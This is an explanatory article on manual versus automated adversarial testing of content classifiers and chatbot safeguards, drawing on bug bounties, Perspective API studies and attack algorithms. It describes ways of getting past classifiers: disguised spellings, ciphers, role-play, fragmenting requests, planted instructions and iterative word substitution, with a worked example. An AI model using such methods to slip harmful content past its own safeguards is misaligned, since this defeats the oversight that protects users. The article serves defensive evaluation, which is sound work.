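# Manual and automated adversarial testing of deployed content classifiers, and which findings generalise

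## Content classifiers, bypasses and the two ways of testing

A content classifier is a machine-learning model that scores text or images for policy violations and blocks or flags whatever scores above a threshold. Large platforms depend on classifiers because of the volume of content they handle. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) reports that Facebook and Instagram users produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content in a single quarter. Companies that run AI chatbots also use classifiers, to stop the chatbots from helping with weapons or cyberattacks. Some users try to get forbidden material past a classifier, so its owner, or a researcher with the owner's consent, tries to do it first, which is called red teaming. Red teaming can be manual, with a person trying one wording after another, or automated, with a program generating thousands of attacks. Practitioners disagree about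 what each kind of test is worth.

The most familiar use of classifiers is moderating posts and comments. A platform runs each new post through the model and, depending on the score, leaves it up, removes it or sends it to a human reviewer. Two widely used examples are Google's Perspective API, which rates comments for toxicity, and the free moderation model that OpenAI offers developers. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the OpenAI model returns an overall yes-or-no flag, plus a flag and a score from 0 to 1 for each of thirteen categories, from harassment to graphic violence. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic blocking decisions.

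Classifiers also check users' prompts before an AI model answers them. Prompt-injection detectors, which are closely related, look for instructions that an outsider has planted in a web page or an email for an AI model to obey. Other classifiers check what the model writes. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) guarded Anthropic's Claude with one classifier for prompts and a second that rescores the answer as each new fragment appears, so that it can cut the answer off midway. Because an answer in code words can look harmless on its own, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with a classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. To save money, they then had a cheaper model screen every exchange and pass only the suspicious ones, about a tenth of the traffic, to the main classifier.

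### Scores, thresholds and false positives

Someone has to set the threshold, which is the score a post must reach before the system acts on it. Suppose 10,000 posts arrive and 100 of them violate the policy. At a fairly high threshold, the classifier catches 90 violations but also flags 198 (2%) of the 9,900 permitted posts, which are false positives. At a lower threshold, it catches 96 violations and wrongly flags 495 permitted posts (5%).

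| | Violating posts caught | Violating posts missed | Permitted posts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | 90 | 10 | 198 | 31% |
| Lower threshold | 96 | 4 | 495 | 16% |

The six extra catches come with 297 extra false positives, about fifty for each. Most flags are wrong at either setting because permitted posts outnumber violating ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate on permitted posts produces more flags than a high detection rate on violating ones. The share of wrong flags rises as violations become rarer. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.20 to 0.21% in the second quarter of 2026. At 0.20%, or 20 violating posts in 10,000, the same classifier at the higher threshold would produce 18 correct flags and about 200 wrong ones.

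Yet Meta puts the precision of its enforcement on Facebook, the share of its actions that were correct, at about 91%. To match that, a classifier working alone that caught 90 violations in the 10,000 posts above could wrongly flag only about nine others. A platform that wants such precision has to build a much better classifier, pay people to check the flags, or set its thresholds high, which leaves more room for evasion.

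Developers of chatbot safeguards tend to set a limit on false positives before choosing a threshold. Sharma and colleagues tried combinations of thresholds for their two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most attacks within several limits. One limit was that false positives on a set of real multi-turn conversations could rise by at most half a percentage point. Their earlier prototype, which outside testers had spent thousands of hours attacking, refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. The improved version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, and Cunningham and colleagues later reported a system that flagged 0.05% of traffic. Results of attacks on a classifier need to be reported with the share of traffic it refuses or flags, because a system that refuses nearly half of everything is hard to bypass simply because it refuses so much.

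Anthropic describes the same trade-off as a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifier deliberately blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company made this margin larger than ever before for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. Changing the threshold only moves a given classifier along its trade-off, but retraining can improve the trade-off itself. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that rewritten rules and new training data cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. The company also checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, though this assurance is less precise than the 85% figure.

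### What counts as a bypass

A bypass is violating content that a classifier should have caught but missed because someone worded or altered it to avoid detection. Writers on chatbots usually say "jailbreak", and Anthropic treats the two words as synonyms. The content must still be a violation in its final form. Otherwise, anyone could bypass a moderation system by rewriting a threat as a birthday greeting.

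Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) formalise this in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. Let F be the classifier, x the original text and x′ the altered one. The attack succeeds if x′ meets a goal condition G(F, x′), for instance that F now labels the text as harmless, and satisfies every constraint C₁(x, x′), …, Cₙ(x, x′). They list four kinds of constraint: the text keeps its meaning, it stays grammatical, it overlaps closely with the original, and readers do not suspect tampering. Which constraints apply depends on the attacker. For example, they mention that people who download illegal PDFs know the file has been altered and do not care. Much of moderation resembles this case. A reader of an abusive post can put up with odd spelling as long as the abuse comes across, so preserving meaning matters most.

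Automated tools often change the meaning of the text they alter. *TCAB* (2022), a collection of machine-generated attacks on text classifiers, includes one that replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic" in a negative review, which made the review positive, so the classifier's new label was correct. Morris and colleagues asked people whether two leading word-substitution attacks had preserved the meaning of reviews, and the average ratings were 3.28 and 2.70 on a scale where 4 meant "agree". When they tightened the constraints on the better-rated attack until its output satisfied human judges, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

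Those classifiers sorted reviews into positive and negative. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov, 2022) included two that look for hate speech and offensive language in tweets, and had five annotators compare each altered text with its original. It concluded that up to 70% of the supposed successes should be discarded because the meaning had changed, and proposed reporting a "real" attack success rate that counts only attacks that preserve the meaning. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026), a study of typographic tricks against moderation systems, also argues that the evasion rate alone cannot measure success, since human readers must still recognise the harmful content.

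An attack on a chatbot's classifier must still produce a useful answer. Sharma and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the answer earned at least half the score that an unguarded model earned on a checklist of relevant details. Disguise can make answers much worse. Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks that split up the request and disguised the reply to questions from a hard science exam. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other.

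A bypass also differs from an ordinary error because it is deliberate. In the example above, nobody had tried to disguise the ten violating posts that the higher threshold missed. A platform can estimate how many such posts it misses by having people label a sample of everyday traffic. This won't show how well the classifier handles someone looking for its blind spots, because such people don't write everyday posts. Texts collected from live platforms include both ordinary errors and bypasses. *EvoHarmBench* (2026) draws on 5,002 texts that got past moderation on shopping, social media and local-service platforms until users reported them, and it uses a language model to keep only those that show signs of deliberate evasion. Under this benchmark, a moderation system should flag both the plain and the disguised version of a harmful text, and it gets no credit for only noticing the disguise.

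Sometimes the fault lies outside the classifier. One tester in the exercise run by Sharma and colleagues seemed to have found a universal bypass. The classifier had in fact flagged the answers correctly, but a programming mistake let up to 128 more tokens (fragments of words) reach the user after the flag.

### What changes once a classifier is deployed

A researcher who has a classifier on their own computer can query it as often as they like and inspect every number inside it. Someone who tests a deployed classifier usually has only black-box access, which means they can submit inputs and see what comes back. Rate limits, such as those on OpenAI's free moderation model, also cap the number of queries, and some automated attacks need a great many. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) note in *The Attacker Moves Second* that GCG, a well-known attack on language models, makes 256,000 queries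 (512 at each of 500 steps) to produce one short string. Testers without permission also put their accounts at risk, because OpenAI suggests that developers use its flags to intervene with accounts that submit flagged content, and a tester's account would look like any other that does so.

The classifier may also change during the test. In February 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored a public set of about 100,000 text snippets that the Perspective API had scored before September 2020 (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023). The number that counted as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, though the texts and the threshold of 0.5 were the same. For one set of results published months earlier, a toxicity measure had dropped from 33.2% to 23.6%, and they found no announcement explaining the change. When changes are unannounced, a tester cannot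 tell whether a new wording worked because of the wording itself or because the model had changed. OpenAI does warn that it plans to upgrade its moderation model continuously and that rules relying on particular scores may need recalibration. Perspective closes on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, so nobody will be able to repeat tests on it after that.

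A deployed classifier works alongside other safeguards. Anthropic combines its classifiers with limits on who gets access, training the model to refuse, and later review of usage. An attack that gets past the classifier may still fail because the model refuses, so a system may hold up under testing even though its classifier is weak.

How much the tester learns from each attempt makes a large difference, and Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels:

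- **Full internals.** The tester has the model's parameters and can calculate which small change to the input would lower the score fastest.
- **Scores.** The tester sees the number but not how the model arrived at it. If the threshold is 0.80 and a rewording moves the score from 0.97 to 0.88, the post is still blocked, but the tester knows to continue in that direction.
- **Verdict only.** The tester sees "blocked" or "allowed". Both versions of that post look like the same failure.

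Anyone who signs up can get scores from OpenAI's moderation model. Fable 5 users get less information. They learn that the system has blocked their request, and a weaker model answers instead.

### Static and adaptive, manual and automated

A static test set is a fixed list of attacks, written before anyone chose or built the classifier under test. It takes little effort to run and lets people compare classifiers on the same attacks. An adaptive attack changes in response to how a particular defence behaves. Nasr and colleagues argue that only adaptive attacks give credible evidence of robustness, because developers often train and test their defences on examples from the same public lists, and real attackers can use attacks that aren't on those lists.

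The distinction between static and adaptive testing is separate from the one between manual and automated testing. In purely manual testing, a person thinks up each attack, submits it, reads the result and decides what to try next, while in fully automated testing a program does all of this. Nasr and colleagues describe a loop in which the program proposes candidate attacks, scores them, selects the promising ones and updates its approach, and they treat a human tester as running the same loop mentally. Manual testing can be static, as when a person pastes in old attacks from a website, and automated testing can be adaptive, as when a program rewrites its attack after every refusal.

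Most serious work combines manual and automated testing. Some of the people who attacked Sharma and colleagues' prototype used other language models to help develop their attacks. Nobody in the paid public programme found a technique that got fully detailed answers to every target question from Cunningham and colleagues' two-stage system. Experts outside the programme did, with "substantial effort and automated tools", so it is hard to credit that result to either method alone.

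Comparisons between methods usually rest on the attack success rate. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a standard test suite for attacks on chatbots, define it as the share of test cases that work:

ASR = (1/N) · Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

Here N is the number of test cases, f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to the i-th case, and c is 1 if that answer shows the forbidden behaviour y and 0 otherwise. Other researchers count the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked. The two measures can differ greatly. A tester who succeeds on all ten targets, but needs 200 tries for each, scores 0.5% by attempts and 100% by scenarios.

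Practitioners disagree about three questions. The first is which method finds more bypasses. Mazeika and colleagues wrote in 2024 that manual red teaming "suffers from poor scalability" and could not cover the range of things a model might encounter, but Nasr and colleagues found a year later that expert humans still routinely outdid the automated attacks then available. The second is what a single bypass proves. In June 2026 the US government put export controls on Fable 5 after it learned of one report, from researchers at Amazon, of a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic maintained that the technique had reached only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. The third is how much of any finding carries over to other classifiers, to untried attacks, or to the same classifier after a repair, which remains unclear. Anthropic's retrained classifier now blocks the technique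 from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but that figure does not measure how well it blocks other techniques.

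## The case for testing by hand

The main argument for manual testing is that content policies are about what a text means, and people understand meaning better than the programs that generate attacks. A person can tell at once whether a reworded threat is still a threat. Someone who knows a community also knows which slurs its members have reclaimed and which innocent-looking phrases they use as insults. A careful reader of the policy may notice a kind of abuse that its writers forgot, which a program that only tries to change the classifier's output is not designed to look for. People also learn from few attempts. A tester can drop an approach after three or four refusals and try something unrelated, whereas GCG makes 256,000 queries to refine a single string.

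Research on Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, shows where a human tester's knowledge is useful. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that used or studied the service and reports that its failures were worst where meaning depended on context. Perspective scored each text without the surrounding conversation or any information about who was speaking to whom. It rated replies that argued against hate speech as hateful, penalised reclaimed slurs, and missed hatred that readers have to infer from background knowledge. It also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, which its documentation didn't mention. Someone might discover that limit by pasting in a long comment out of curiosity, but a program that only swaps words in short comments never would.

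### Hand edits to Perspective in 2017

Perspective was also the target of an early demonstration of manual testing. In February 2017, the month it launched, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues tested it through a public web page that scored any phrase a visitor typed (*Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, 2017). They could see the score but not the model or its training data. They took nine rude phrases about climate change, Brexit and the US election from the website's own examples and altered the insulting words by hand, misspelling some and putting punctuation or spaces inside others. They then negated the original versions, so that the phrases no longer insulted anyone.

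| Version of the nine phrases | Lowest toxicity score | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original insults | 79% | 85% | 91% |
| Insults with altered spelling | 2% | 14% | 20% |
| Negated, harmless versions | 65% | 76% | 84% |

Every harmless version scored far above every disguised insult, so no threshold could have allowed the harmless versions while blocking the insults. Hosseini and colleagues also noticed that an alteration that hid a word in one phrase was likely to hide it in others, so an attacker could compile a list of working misspellings and reuse it. Random alterations were less effective, which suggests that the testers' judgement helped.

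Hosseini and colleagues chose nine phrases to demonstrate different kinds of error and did not count the alterations that failed, so their study can't be used to calculate an attack success rate. They suggested training on altered spellings, adding a spell checker, or temporarily blocking users after repeated failures. They said that training could never cover every variant and that a spell checker might produce more false positives.

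The 2017 scores come from a model that Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind Perspective, replaced long ago. Perspective later handled up to 500 million requests a day, for publishers including the New York Times. Jigsaw retrained it during that time, but it still had trouble with meaning. Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, tested an updated version on a benchmark they called Selected Adversarial SemanticS and found "troubling shortcomings" in a number of the benchmark's categories.

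Perspective will shut down within weeks. Jigsaw says demand for standalone tools of this kind has fallen, and it is not directly helping users move to another. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers can still study how it rated those texts, but not how it would have rated new ones.

### How a tester works

A tester begins with a guess about what the classifier responds to. *Machine Learning Suites for Online Toxicity Detection* (2018) gives the example of an apology from Twitter that Perspective rated as toxic, with a score of 0.77. The guess was that one mildly vulgar word accounted for much of the score.

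The tester next writes a matched pair, two texts that differ only in the suspected feature. Here the pair would be the original apology and the same apology with a polite substitute for the vulgar word. If the polite version scores much lower, the result supports the guess. The tester also has to rule out other explanations, one at a time. In the 2018 study, writing the message out twice raised the score to 0.82, and changing "we" to "I" or adding an exclamation mark raised it to 0.79. These shifts are small, so length, person and punctuation probably don't explain why Perspective rated an apology as toxic.

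Changing one thing at a time matters most to developers repairing the classifier. Several phrases in the 2017 study contained two or more altered words, and their scores fell, but the results do not show which alteration was responsible. Although an attacker doesn't need to know this, a developer who doesn't know may address the wrong alteration.

When the system shows just "blocked" or "allowed", a matched pair of texts is informative only if one passes and the other doesn't, so testers look for wordings close to the boundary. Chatbots can also answer the same prompt differently, so testers run each text several times. If a disguised text gets through, they check that it still breaks the policy.

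Finally, the tester revises the guess or tries it on new material. False positives are often a good source of new guesses. In Jigsaw's own early tests, a man's plain statement that he was gay scored as toxic. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) traces errors like this to the training data, in which most comments that mentioned certain identities were abusive, so the model learned to associate the words themselves with toxicity. A tester who knows this can ask which other words appear mainly in abusive comments, and which kinds of abuse use none of those words.

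Few testers are this orderly in practice. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who had attacked chatbots, most of them during the first weeks after ChatGPT's release, and asked them to demonstrate their attacks on screen. The group included machine-learning engineers, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. The interviewees described the work as tinkering more than engineering, and one compared it to "hacking at something with a machete". Inie and colleagues identified 12 strategies and 35 techniques from the interviews. They also call the activity a team effort, because the interviewees constantly borrowed and adapted each other's published attempts.

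Inie and colleagues recruited the people who were most active in public discussions of jailbreaking, so their findings may not describe staff whom a platform pays to test its moderation. Still, loose experimenting seems well suited to finding a bypass, and controlled comparison of matched pairs to learning afterwards why it works.

### The human trials of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has run manual tests on a much larger scale, on the classifiers that stop its chatbot Claude from helping with weapons. Sharma and colleagues began with a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for the flaws they find. They received 800 applications, used an AI model to grade most applicants for effort, skill and ethics, and invited 405. Of these, 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked at least three times. The testers had two months, a description of the system,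 and ten target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Rewards reached $15,000 and depended on how many of the ten questions a technique could get the model to answer with half the detail an unguarded model would give. For most of the programme, testers who submitted a report learned which of their answers had passed and could then try once more. Sharma and colleagues estimated the total effort from usage logs, calibrated against the hours that 69 testers reported in a survey. Their mean estimate is 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Anthropic usually quotes the bottom of that range, as "over 3,000 hours", which is sensible because people may overstate their hours.

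Nobody found a universal bypass. None of the testers' 113 reports answered all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail an unguarded model would give. Nine reports answered more than six questions at that standard. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail, no report answered more than five, and no tester answered more than six across all their reports. Only four reports answered the hardest question, while more than 30 answered the easiest.

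The two most successful strategies were rewording the question until it sounded harmless and drawing out very long answers, which were likely to mention more of the items on the grader's checklist. Sharma and colleagues argue that both exploited the grading more than they defeated the classifiers, and that many high-scoring answers would have been of little practical use. As a check, they ran a sample of the testers' prompts on a model with no safeguards, and only about 16% produced a passing answer. The testers had apparently softened their questions so much that even a model without safeguards no longer gave them what they wanted. Well-known universal jailbreaks, which work on models without classifiers, did not appear among the successful attacks.

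In February 2025 Anthropic opened a guarded version of Claude to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons and an automatic grader that told people whether they had passed. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats. Nobody cleared all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. One of them, a team of two, had a universal bypass. Anthropic called another entrant's method borderline because it involved feeding the model parts of one answer and adapting the prompt for several other questions. The remaining two entrants' methods did not meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic paid the four entrants a total of $55,000.

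The methods that worked in the demonstration were more varied than those in the bounty. People used codes and ciphers to get answers past the output classifier, set up role-play scenarios, replaced dangerous terms with harmless ones, and planted instructions in their prompts. A later Anthropic post, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, mentions one universal bypass in a "bug bounty program", which fits the result of the public demonstration but not that of the invited bounty.

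Cunningham and colleagues then used paid testers to compare four designs. The questions were again about weapons, but there were eight of them, and the top rewards were $25,000 to $35,000. The researchers counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of the eight questions at half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk bypasses | Bypasses per 1,000 attempts |
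|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| Single classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Cheap first screen, then a stronger classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Final system, with a screen that reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

Testing both shaped and evaluated these successive designs. Attackers got past the separate prompt and answer classifiers by scattering fragments of a request through harmless material, or by having the model reply in a private code, so the later designs read the prompt and answer together. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and nobody got answers to all eight questions, even at half detail. The one high-risk bypass took 30 hours to find.

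The ranking at the bottom of the table is less certain than its decimal places make it look. If the final system had been no better than the first, testers would have found between three and four high-risk bypasses on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. The rules also changed between trials. For the last two systems, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions and showed testers the old ones with their grading checklists. Some testers were probably running scripts rather than working purely by hand, since they made 198,000 attempts in 1,736 hours, or almost two a minute.

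### What it means when testers find nothing

The public demonstration shows how much a null result can depend on when the test stops. If Anthropic had closed it after five days, it would have reported that hundreds of people had failed to get through the eight questions. Anthropic deliberately left the classifiers unchanged all week, so the system was no weaker on the sixth day.

Luck could also explain why the bounty and the demonstration had different results, even if their systems were equally hard to break. Suppose that one participant in 339 could find a universal bypass of either system, the rate seen in the demonstration. A group of 183 testers would then have about a 58% chance of finding none. If we count hours instead of people and assume one success per 3,700 hours, the chance of finding none in the bounty's 4,720 hours is 28%.

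However, the demonstration and the bounty differed in ways that make it hard to say why their outcomes diverged. The demonstration covered only chemical weapons and had eight targets instead of ten. Its grader gave instant feedback, while people in the bounty had one retry. A real attacker would have neither, and would have to follow an answer to find out whether it was any good. Anthropic also points out that outside a contest it could investigate users who repeatedly set off the classifiers and update the system during an attack.

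The bounty found no universal bypass, but the prototype it tested refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Cunningham and colleagues later tested their own version of the same two-classifier design, set to refuse only 0.073%. Testers found four techniques that drew answers to every target question at half detail, after an average of 27 hours of work each. The bounty's result therefore did not show how well the design would resist attack at a refusal rate customers would accept.

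What testers miss also depends on who they are and what they are looking for. Only experts from outside the paid programme broke the third system in the table with universal techniques. Money may also have limited the search, because the first bounty paid out for half the detail of an unguarded model and gave nobody a reason to push further. A search for universal bypasses can also miss narrower ones. According to SecurityWeek, more than 1,000 hours of bounty testing on the classifiers for Claude Fable 5 found no universal bypass. The Amazon report that led to export controls on the model came in the same month. Anthropic had also set those safeguards cautiously. At launch, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

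Manual testing is useful even when it finds no bypass. In the bounty, 183 people with a description of the system and a chance to win $15,000 found no universal bypass in two months. Some of them presumably tried the well-known jailbreaks first, so this is good evidence that the prototype stopped casual attackers who copy techniques from the internet. The result also gives a rough minimum for the effort an attack takes, but it cannot show that no attack exists. When testers succeed, the time they needed is more informative. The single universal technique against the second system in the table took 100 hours to find, compared with an average of 27 hours for the four against the first.

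### Objections to manual testing

Manual testing takes a lot of labour. The first bounty's 4,720 hours are more than two years of full-time work for one person, spent on ten questions. But a bounty pays for results, not hours. Anthropic paid $95,000, or about $20 for each estimated hour, and the demonstration cost about $15 an hour in prizes. These figures leave out staff time and computing, and they look low partly because most participants earned little or nothing. A company that employed its testers would pay much more.

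Testers also differ widely in skill. All 339 participants in the demonstration got past the first question and only four entrants got past the last, so a test with a few dozen people could easily miss everyone capable of finishing. Defenders of manual testing answer that real attackers vary just as much, and that amateurs are worth including. Inie and colleagues cite a study with 92 participants in which people without specialist training could jailbreak chatbots effectively, although those who rated their own knowledge higher tended to do better. Testing with amateurs can therefore help estimate what ordinary users will manage, but not what the most capable attackers will, as the experts outside Anthropic's programme demonstrated. A developer who worries about those attackers has to recruit people like them.

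Someone who tests a moderation classifier for threats or sexual abuse by hand has to write and read such material for hours. The weapons trials offer no evidence on how this affects people. The obvious danger there was spreading hazardous knowledge, and Sharma and colleagues chose target questions that they did not regard as information hazards. Moderation testers can reduce their exposure by working out the disguises on mild content, as Hosseini and colleagues did with everyday political insults, and having a program apply them to the worst material. But a classifier may treat a disguised slur and a disguised threat differently, so someone still has to look at a sample of the worst material.

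The hardest objection to answer is that testing by hand covers too little. A few hundred people can't try every topic, language and style of disguise, and the results depend heavily on which targets the organisers pick. If the first bounty had used only its easiest questions, the classifiers would have looked much weaker. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a real attacker would need answered, which makes a small set more relevant but no larger. They also gave a language model written descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and used it to generate new attacks for training the classifiers, so one person's idea could become many test cases. Cunningham and colleagues rely heavily on synthetic tests for day-to-day development but still consider regular human testing essential, because developers who use only synthetic benchmarks can end up with a classifier that fits a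 limited set of test cases.

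## The case for automated attack generation

A program can try the same hundred disguises on every rule in a content policy, in every language the classifier handles. People test less evenly. In a contest that Nasr and colleagues ran against defences for AI agents, only three of the more than 500 entrants attempted all 29 scenarios on which the researchers also ran an automated attack.

A program is also easy to rerun, which matters because deployed classifiers change often, sometimes without notice, as Perspective did. After retraining a classifier, the owner can have the program repeat its whole search overnight, whereas a second bounty would mean recruiting and paying people again. The owner needs to rerun the full search because replaying last month's successful attacks is only a static test.

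Automation also produces enough examples to train on. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), which announced an automated attacker of the same name, argues that human testers find valuable attacks but can't supply the volume and variety that training requires.

### The attack loop

Nearly every automated attack repeats the four steps that Nasr and colleagues describe: propose candidates, score them, select the promising ones, and update. For example, a classifier that flags anything scoring 0.50 or more might give the mild insult "Only a fool would believe this" a score of 0.86. (All scores here are invented.) The attack program first deletes each of the six words in turn to measure its effect on the score. Without "fool" the score drops to 0.12, without "believe" it drops to 0.79, and the other deletions change almost nothing. The program therefore works on "fool" first, then "believe".

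| Round | Candidate | Score | Same insult? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only a genius would believe this | 0.09 | No | Rejected |
| 1 | Only a dunce would believe this | 0.74 | Yes | Dropped |
| 1 | Only a simpleton would believe this | 0.61 | Yes | Kept for round 2 |
| 2 | Only a simpleton would doubt this | 0.31 | No | Rejected |
| 2 | Only a simpleton would accept this | 0.58 | Yes | Dropped |
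| 2 | Only a simpleton would swallow this | 0.46 | Yes | Bypass |

The proposal step in each round is writing three candidates. The classifier scores them, and the program selects the lowest-scoring one that is still the same insult. The update step makes that sentence the new starting point. The attack takes 13 queries: one for the original, six for the deletions and six for the candidates.

In both rounds, the sentence with the lowest score no longer conveyed the original insult. A program that only minimised the score would have chosen "genius" and reported a success. The attack also depended on seeing the scores. Without them, "dunce" and "simpleton" would have seemed equally ineffective.

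### Four families of attack

Automated attacks differ mainly in how they propose candidates and what they update.

Gradient methods calculate the next edit from the classifier's own parameters. The model represents each word or fragment of a word as a long list of numbers, and the calculation shows how to change those numbers so that the score falls fastest. The changed numbers rarely match a real word, so the program has to take the nearest one, which can lose much of the benefit. Nasr and colleagues consider these attacks unreliable against language models and used them on only one of their 12 defences. The resulting text can also look bizarre. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, set gradient methods aside because real users, even hostile ones, would be unlikely to write such things.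 A classifier's owner can use gradients directly, but an outsider without the parameters has to attack a stand-in model and hope that the result carries over to the deployed one.

Search by mutation keeps a pool of candidate attacks, alters some of them, and carries the best into the next round. Simple versions swap words or letters. In Nasr and colleagues' version, a language model read earlier attempts with their results and wrote eight new candidates at a time. To keep near-copies from filling the pool, the program stored the best attack for each range of length and diversity.

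Automated search needs graded feedback from the target, though not access to its internals. Nasr and colleagues point out that with only a yes or no, search becomes random guessing. They had a second language model examine the target's response and grade each attempt from 1 to 10. That works on a chatbot or an agent, whose response shows how close the attack came. If a moderation classifier returns only "blocked", the grader has no basis for a score. The number of queries is another constraint. Nasr and colleagues allowed 800 per scenario, though most runs stopped improving after 100 to 200, and even 100 flagged posts from one account could get a tester banned.

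Reinforcement learning changes the attacker itself. A language model writes an attack and receives a reward based on how well it worked, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make rewarded kinds of attack more likely. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker five tries per session, with the response and a score after each, and ran 32 sessions for each sample, or 160 attempts. The attacker did badly at first, but against one defence its score jumped after it found a few partial successes and began refining them.

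An automated attacker can be trained with a reward as crude as success or failure, but it needs some successes to learn from. If the classifier blocks every early attempt and reveals no scores, the attacker has nothing to learn from. Training also takes many queries, and the classifier should stay the same throughout, or change only in ways the trainer controls. Outsiders can rarely arrange this with a deployed system, but its owner can by training the attacker against a private copy.

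The method that needs the fewest resources is to prompt a language model to rewrite a text so that a classifier will miss it. This can work without any feedback, so it is also the easiest to use on a deployed system. Lal, Lahoti and colleagues (2024) tried it on Perspective in *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers*. In one set of tests, 48% of the comments rewritten by Google's PaLM 2 model got past the classifier. When the researchers had the model first explain why each comment was toxic, the figure rose to 57%. For three methods that edited individual words, it was between 2% and 8%.

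A prompted model can draw on how classifiers tend to fail, but it has no information about the specific classifier under test. Unless someone feeds the results back, its hundredth attempt will be no better informed than its first. The model may also refuse to write abuse. Lal and colleagues switched off PaLM 2's safety filters, which an outside tester may not be able to do.

### ToxicTrap

*Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues, 2023) describes ToxicTrap, an early attack on toxicity classifiers that runs almost exactly the loop shown above. The attack starts with a comment that the classifier correctly flags and masks each word in turn to rank the words by importance. It then works down the ranking, trying 20 near-synonyms and small spelling changes for each word, until the classifier rates the comment as benign. If a classifier can attach several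 labels to one comment, such as "insult" and "threat", the attack must remove every toxic label at once.

Bespalov and colleagues at Amazon Web Services attacked three classifiers they had trained on Wikipedia comments and tweets. They compared several ways of searching for attacks. The success rates below are shares of the comments they attacked.

| Search method | Success on Wikipedia comments | Average queries | Success on tweets | Average queries |
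|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word at a time, ranked by gradients | 98.7% | 27 | 67.6% | 50 |
| One word at a time, ranked by masking | 99.3% | 48 | 72.2% | 48 |
| Beam search (keeps several candidates) | 99.7% | 659 | 90.1% | 442 |
| Genetic search (mutates a pool) | 92.7% | 846 | 80.5% | 1,026 |

On Wikipedia comments, access to the model's internals nearly halved the number of queries but didn't raise the success rate. The simple method that used only scores did about as well as beam search with a fraction of the queries. The tweet classifier was harder to fool, and beam search's extra queries improved the success rate substantially. Beam search is therefore the better choice for tweets when access is unlimited, though someone facing a rate limit might accept a 72% success rate to use fewer queries.

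At its average number of queries per comment, the masking method would need about 424,000 queries to attack all 8,909 toxic comments in the Wikipedia test set. A person submitting two queries a minute would need about 3,500 hours. The program can do it unattended, as long as it runs against the owner's copy of the classifier and not a public service with a rate limit.

These classifiers were small, undeployed models, and they were very brittle. In one example, the score for "The village idiot" fell from 93% to under 0.1% when ToxicTrap replaced the last word with a cruder insult. The success rates count every altered text that passed ToxicTrap's automatic checks on meaning, so they are only as reliable as those checks.

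### Checking the meaning

ToxicTrap's recommended recipe checks that an attack changes no more than a tenth of the words, that each replacement is the same part of speech as the original, and that the new text is close enough to the old one according to a sentence encoder. The encoder turns each sentence into a list of numbers, so that a program can measure how far apart two sentences are.

Words that are close in this sense can still differ in meaning. "Fool" and "genius" turn up in similar sentences, so a naive measure may treat them as neighbours. Many attacks therefore take their synonyms from a word list built to keep opposites apart. The source of the synonyms matters a great deal. When Bespalov and colleagues had a language model choose the substitutes instead, it replaced one slur with "wolf" and another with "child". The classifier rated both texts as benign, so the attack counted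 them as successes, although the slurs were gone.

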